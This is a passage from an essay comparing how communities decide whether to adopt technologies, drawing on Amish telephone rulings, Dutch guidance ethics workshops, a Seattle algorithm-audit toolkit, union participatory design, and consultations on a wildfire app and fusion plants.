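Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the guidance works. They could recruit 600 people about to buy a video doorbell, and give half the six questions and the other half a page of the same length about battery life. Three months later they could check who had bought one, where the camera pointed, which alerts were on and whether the neighbours knew about it. The number of doorbells sold would be a bad measure of success, because some people would think carefully and still want one. It would be more useful to ask both groups whether they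 would make the same choice again, and to ask the neighbours a similar question.

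## Guidance written for communities, and what it has changed

Groups can make some choices about technology that would be too great a sacrifice for one person acting alone, as when a whole football team gives up Snapchat. To do so, they need a way to reach a decision and a way to get members to keep to it. Amish churches have both, although almost none of their guidance is in writing.

### How an Amish church decides

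More than 300,000 Amish people lived in the United States and Canada in 2015, according to Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand*. They belonged to nearly 2,200 church districts of roughly 16 to 20 households each. Every district makes its own rules, so practice varies. Nolt interviewed a man who wants nothing to do with cell phones but holds patents and runs a workshop full of up-to-date machinery, though outsiders often suppose that the Amish reject technology altogether.

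A decision about a new device usually goes through several stages:

1. **Trial.** Some members start using it. Tenner (2005), in *Plain Technology*, reports that bishops allow experiments before they decide whether to approve an innovation. The Amish also watch what happens to everyone else, as CSPO's *We’re becoming a bit more Amish*, a post from a research centre at Arizona State University, points out.
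2. **Judgement.** Members discuss its effects. Peaceful Societies, a website that summarises a 2007 article by Jameson Wetmore, quotes a minister who says they try to work out how an invention will affect them "as a people, as a community, as a church".
3. **Ruling.** Twice a year, before communion, members review the Ordnung, the district's mostly unwritten rules. Each baptised man and woman has an equal vote, but all the leaders are men, and a bishop can slow a change down by keeping it off the agenda.
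4. **Enforcement.** Members promise at baptism to obey the rules. Elizabethtown College's *Regulations* explains that the church can discipline those who break this promise, and may excommunicate them.

René von Schomberg complained that companies never have to show that a product does any good. An Amish district comes close to requiring this, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a change.

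Districts often limit a device rather than ban it. Some limits allow use but not ownership, so a man may hire a driver but not buy a car. Others depend on the place. Schools have the strictest rules, followed by homes, while a builder working for outsiders may have quite advanced tools. Nolt argues that these distinctions, which can look hypocritical, consistently serve to keep people dependent on others, as when someone must ask a neighbour for a lift.

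### The telephone in Lancaster County

The best-known Amish decision concerned telephones in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Telephones spread quickly there after 1898, according to Umble's *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (2003). Promoters founded or developed fourteen telephone companies, and groups of farmers strung private lines from fence post to fence post. Some Amish families had home telephones on party lines, which several households shared.

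Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Old Order Amish man's account of how his community gave up home telephones, one of the few in writing. Two women were talking on the telephone about a third, who had picked up her own receiver and heard them. The quarrel reached the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. Households disconnected their lines in 1910. Families later set up shared telephones in booths at the ends of farm lanes, which kept some of the benefit without having one in the house.

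The Amish had tried the telephone, seen a particular harm, and found an arrangement that reduced it. But Old Order Amish people remember the telephone as a principal issue in a split in which the church lost a fifth of its members. The group that left blames the shunning of outcasts more than the telephone, and the Old Order man also thought there were other issues. His account doesn't include what the women thought about losing their telephones, although church leaders gave women's gossip as one reason for the ban.

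The Old Order Mennonites of the same county had similar beliefs and the same telephones, but decided differently. In 1905 their bishop, Jonas Martin, told members not to own shares in telephone companies. Two years later, after a deacon begged him to avoid a split, he let lay members have telephones and banned them only for clergy. Communities that share a procedure and values can therefore still reach different decisions. In this case, one church gave more weight to the harm from telephones and the other to staying together.

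Accepting a device can divide a church too. *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) summarises a study of kerosene refrigerators in northern Indiana in the 1980s. Most members wanted them and many churches allowed them, but one conservative bishop lost his position and a minority left for Michigan.

### Telephones that fit the rules

Cell phones reopened the question. An essay from Baylor University (2024) contrasts Conservative Mennonites, who buy them without consulting the congregation, with an Old Order Amish church whose members ask first. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a settlement that sent out about 100 construction crews each morning. The crews needed to make calls, but several ministers worried that private text messages would help people have affairs and that smartphones would bring in pornography.

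The settlement's answer was the "black-box phone", an ordinary landline phone attached to a box that connects it to the cellular network. It runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter and is deliberately awkward to carry. Crew members share it, everyone nearby can hear the conversation, and it can't send texts or go online. Nolt visited districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania where members had given up their cell phones for similar boxes.

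Amish and Mennonite communities changed the product as well as the rules, which a parents' association could not do with a tracking app. It helped that their members are numerous enough to support their own suppliers. In 2005, for example, a Mennonite designed a word processor for them with no internet connection, games or sound.

Even so, Ems repeatedly met people who owned a cell phone although their church forbade it. She thinks these members were adapting tools to their work while continuing to talk with their families and churches, rather than exploiting loopholes. But she interviewed about 30 Amish thought leaders, who might be inclined to describe the practice favorably. A phone in a pocket is much harder to supervise than one in a booth, and CSPO offers the simpler explanation that people find it hard to obey a rule when nobody can catch them breaking it.

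The Amish cases are good evidence that a community's guidance can change what people use, since households gave up telephones they already had. It is harder to say whether they were better off. Tenner reports an estimate that more than 90% of Amish young people choose baptism, so most seem to find the life worth keeping. But their schooling stops at the eighth grade, which makes it harder to live any other way, and members who leave after baptism may be shunned.

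A parents' association could run the same kind of trial without the threat of excommunication. Ten families could use the school's tracking app for one term, after setting a date to delete it unless people at a meeting agree to continue. The children would need to be at that meeting.

### Guidance ethics in the Netherlands

Peter-Paul Verbeek and Daniël Tijink designed a procedure for groups that have no Ordnung. They published their guidance ethics approach in 2020 through ECP, a Dutch platform that brings together government, companies and civil society organisations. Participants in a workshop go through three stages:

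1. **Case.** They describe the technology and the particular place where people will use it.
2. **Dialogue.** They list the people it affects, the effects it might have, and the values those effects touch.
3. **Options for action.** They suggest what to change in the technology, in its surroundings and in the behaviour of its users.

The congregation that is thinking of streaming its services, for example, could change the technology by choosing a camera with a fixed, narrow view and software that deletes recordings after a week. It could change the surroundings by keeping some pews out of shot and putting up a sign at the door. It could also change what users do by teaching the volunteers to cut the sound when somebody asks for prayers about an illness. A design team would probably have thought of changing the technology but might have missed the other two kinds of action, which cost less.

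The approach brings together people who work with a technology, people who make it, managers or policy makers, and people it affects, such as patients or residents. Dutch hospitals and local authorities have held these workshops. But the three stages end with a list of options, which the organisation is left to carry out. No study seems to have compared organisations that held a workshop with similar ones that didn't, so the evidence for the approach is mostly that people find it usable.

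Guidance ethics and design for values, the Dutch work on building values into technology, both draw on the theory of technological mediation. Verbeek had earlier applied this theory to the responsibilities of designers. With Tijink, he also used it to advise users and the people who run hospitals and town halls. The theory therefore never required anyone to write only for designers, so those who did must have had other reasons.

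The shared background also has a drawback. If people and technologies always shape each other, it makes little sense to judge from outside whether a technology is acceptable, so Verbeek and Tijink would rather ask how to guide it. That suits a hospital that has already bought the software. The congregation could still conclude that it shouldn't stream at all, but nothing in the three stages prompts it to consider this, whereas an Amish district would start by asking whether to use the technology at all.

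### A toolkit for questioning public algorithms

A Seattle ordinance gave residents a better opportunity to ask whether a technology should be used at all. It requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology, and the public can comment first. Few residents know enough about such systems to question an official, so researchers at the University of Washington worked with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington and community groups on the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit. *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes the toolkit.

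The toolkit has four parts: a definition of AI for use in policy debates, a flowchart for deciding whether a system fits that definition, a worksheet for breaking a system down into its components, and a list of questions for vendors, policy makers and agencies. If the police wanted cameras that read number plates, a neighbourhood group could use the worksheet to find out what the cameras record and what the software does with it, then ask at the council meeting who checks the errors and who else receives the data. The toolkit meets all four conditions of the test for direct guidance, as long as the group has a free evening and officials are required to attend.

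Community advocates helped to shape the toolkit, and Katell, Young and colleagues described what the team had learned from them in an earlier paper (2020). Many useful responses to a harmful system were not technical. The organisations got more from material about their own city and its laws than from general material. Talk of "bias" could lead people to demand more accurate data when the better question was whether anyone should use the system. This last lesson applies well beyond Seattle, because residents may still not want a face recognition system that works equally well on everybody.

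The two papers mainly explain how the team made the toolkit, so they can't show that any official decided differently after being asked its questions. In June 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, voted to stop its agencies from using facial recognition in most cases. The ACLU and its allies had been campaigning for such limits anyway, so the vote is weak evidence that the toolkit had any effect, even if some campaigners had used it.

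### Power over design

Scandinavian participatory design gave groups a different kind of power. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to projects in the 1970s in which researchers worked with trade unions that feared computers would replace their members or make their skills worthless. The projects aimed to give workers a democratic say in the tools they used, and to help researchers learn about the work while workers learned what the technology could do.

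In negotiations, the unions could use what they had learned. In Norway they won agreements that gave employees the right to be informed about new computer systems and to help plan them. In that form, participatory design did guide adoption. A shop steward who understood a planned system could ask the employer to change it, delay it or retrain the staff, with a union's backing.

Much of this power disappeared as the method spread. Verma, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development*, observe that nearly all participatory design projects are started by technologists who want to bring a product to market. By then the question is what the product should be like. Reviews cited by Elmqvist and colleagues similarly found that in AI, most participation informs or consults people, often after developers have made the main technical decisions. Elmqvist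 and colleagues focus on adapting large AI models to particular workplaces and communities because they think no community could afford to take part in training one.

Design justice is more explicit about refusal. As Verma and colleagues summarise it, people must be able to opt out of a project or rethink it from the ground up. Advocates of design justice ask who gets to design, who benefits and who is harmed, and want the people a design affects to lead the work. The Design Justice Network also tells its members to look for what already works in a community before designing anything new. This is useful advice for a school that already has a crossing patrol and is considering a tracking app.

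But the network's principles are written for people who design, and describe the designer as a facilitator. A tenants' group that reads them will learn that it ought to be able to refuse an electronic entry system, but not how to get the landlord to accept its refusal. Union-backed participatory design gave more practical help with that because the union could do the bargaining.

### Residents and a wildfire app

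Two projects from 2026 show what residents can expect when researchers consult them early. For *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) asked people in Los Angeles County about a proposed phone app. Residents would upload photographs of their homes, and AI would estimate the wildfire risk and recommend precautions. The researchers had not yet built the model, so participants saw sketches of eight screens with an invented score of 72 out of 100.

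Thirty residents completed the survey between December 2025 and March 2026, and seven of them also joined a 90-minute online meeting. Two thirds said they would be likely to use the app. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 64% worried about privacy or data security, and 66% said cost might stop them from following the recommendations. One resident feared that the developers might sell information to insurance companies, while others hoped the app would help them keep their insurance.

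Hosseini and colleagues turned the answers into a table of nine values, each with design requirements and the likely consequences of ignoring them. One requirement is that the app stay separate from insurers unless a resident chooses otherwise. Anyone can check whether a later version meets this requirement, which is more than most consultations provide. But the researchers wrote the requirements themselves, call them provisional, and don't report that anyone has committed to following them.

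The sample also represents the burned areas poorly. The January 2025 fires devastated Altadena and Pacific Palisades, but none of the 30 respondents lived in either place, even though the researchers particularly encouraged people there to take part. The team consulted people before building anything, but none of its 31 survey questions asked whether anyone should build the app.

The survey found a need for direct guidance. A third of respondents didn't know what precautions anyone had taken at their property, and 30% couldn't say whether their insurance covered wildfire. A page telling them what to look for in the yard and what to ask their insurer would have helped, without any AI. The researchers proposed such a checklist, but as a feature of the app.

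### Designing a fusion plant that doesn't exist

Verma and colleagues want communities to influence fusion power stations before companies settle on a design. They describe six projects, including focus groups in Wisconsin that lasted six to eight hours and a workshop in Michigan where students and local people designed an imaginary plant. One team wanted to reuse abandoned industrial buildings in Detroit. Another gave the plant see-through walls to represent the value of transparency.

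The participants enjoyed being heard. Nobody in the focus group sessions was making the key decisions about fusion, and the participants there were keen to know who was. Verma and colleagues admit that researchers designed most of the activities and that their work mostly involved or collaborated with people without giving them power to decide. They imagine communities using their own money to commission experts, who would defer to the communities.

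They also urge developers not to force a technology on a community that will not accept it. This is good advice, but it leaves the decision with the developer. They complain that late consultation amounts to a referendum on a finished project. Residents at the Michigan workshop did not even have the power to say no, which a real referendum would have given them.

Their most encouraging example, which they mention only briefly, comes from Canada. Specialists and people living near a proposed store for nuclear waste spent fourteen years learning from one another, and the community consented. The organisation in charge had promised to build only where it found willing hosts, so the residents' refusal would have counted.

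### Authority, resources and refusal

The cases differ more in what happens after the discussion than in how well people discuss.

| Case | Who makes the final decision | What the group needs | Whether it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amish church district | The members, though a bishop can delay them | Regular meetings, shared beliefs and a hold over members | Yes, within the law |
| Guidance ethics workshop | Usually the organisation that holds it | A facilitator and the right people in one room | Only if the organisation agrees |
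| Washington toolkit | Elected officials | Volunteers, information and a public meeting | No, but it can campaign |
| Participatory design with a union | The employer, after bargaining | A union with money and expert help | Partly, by withholding cooperation |
| Wildfire study | The research team | Time to answer a survey | Each resident can ignore the app |
| Fusion workshop in Michigan | Developers and regulators who were not bound by it | A free day | No |

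The Amish and the unions have the clearest record of changing what happened, and both had authority before they started discussing a particular technology. Six cases can't prove that authority made the difference, since the Amish also share a faith and the unions had sympathetic governments. But it is easy to see how authority could help. A developer has to adopt the requirement to keep insurers away from wildfire data before it protects anyone, whereas the Lancaster ruling took effect as soon as families disconnected their telephones.

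Communities can discuss a technology with few resources, as the Amish do without a facilitator or a worksheet. They need more resources to find out what a system does and to keep up the pressure afterwards, which is why the Washington advocates needed the ACLU and Norwegian workers needed a union. A parents' association has no such organisation behind it, though it could ask a national parents' organisation to question the tracking company once on behalf of many schools.

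A group that can refuse a technology can also take that choice away from its own members. If the association persuades the school to reject the app, a father whose son has seizures on the way home loses something he may badly need. An exception for such families would do little harm to the others. The Amish allow fewer exceptions, and a member who can't accept a ruling may have to leave the church.

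Outsiders can overrule even a united community. ABA Journal's *Amish family ordered by state appellate court to use electric sewer pump* reports a case from Sugar Grove Township in Pennsylvania, which requires properties beside its sewer to connect to it. A divided court ordered an Old Order Amish family to connect using an electric pump, despite their religious objection to electricity. That objection gave them a much stronger argument than simple dislike of the pump would have. The Justice Department (2025) later filed a federal complaint concerning the township's Old Order Amish, who make up about a quarter of its population.
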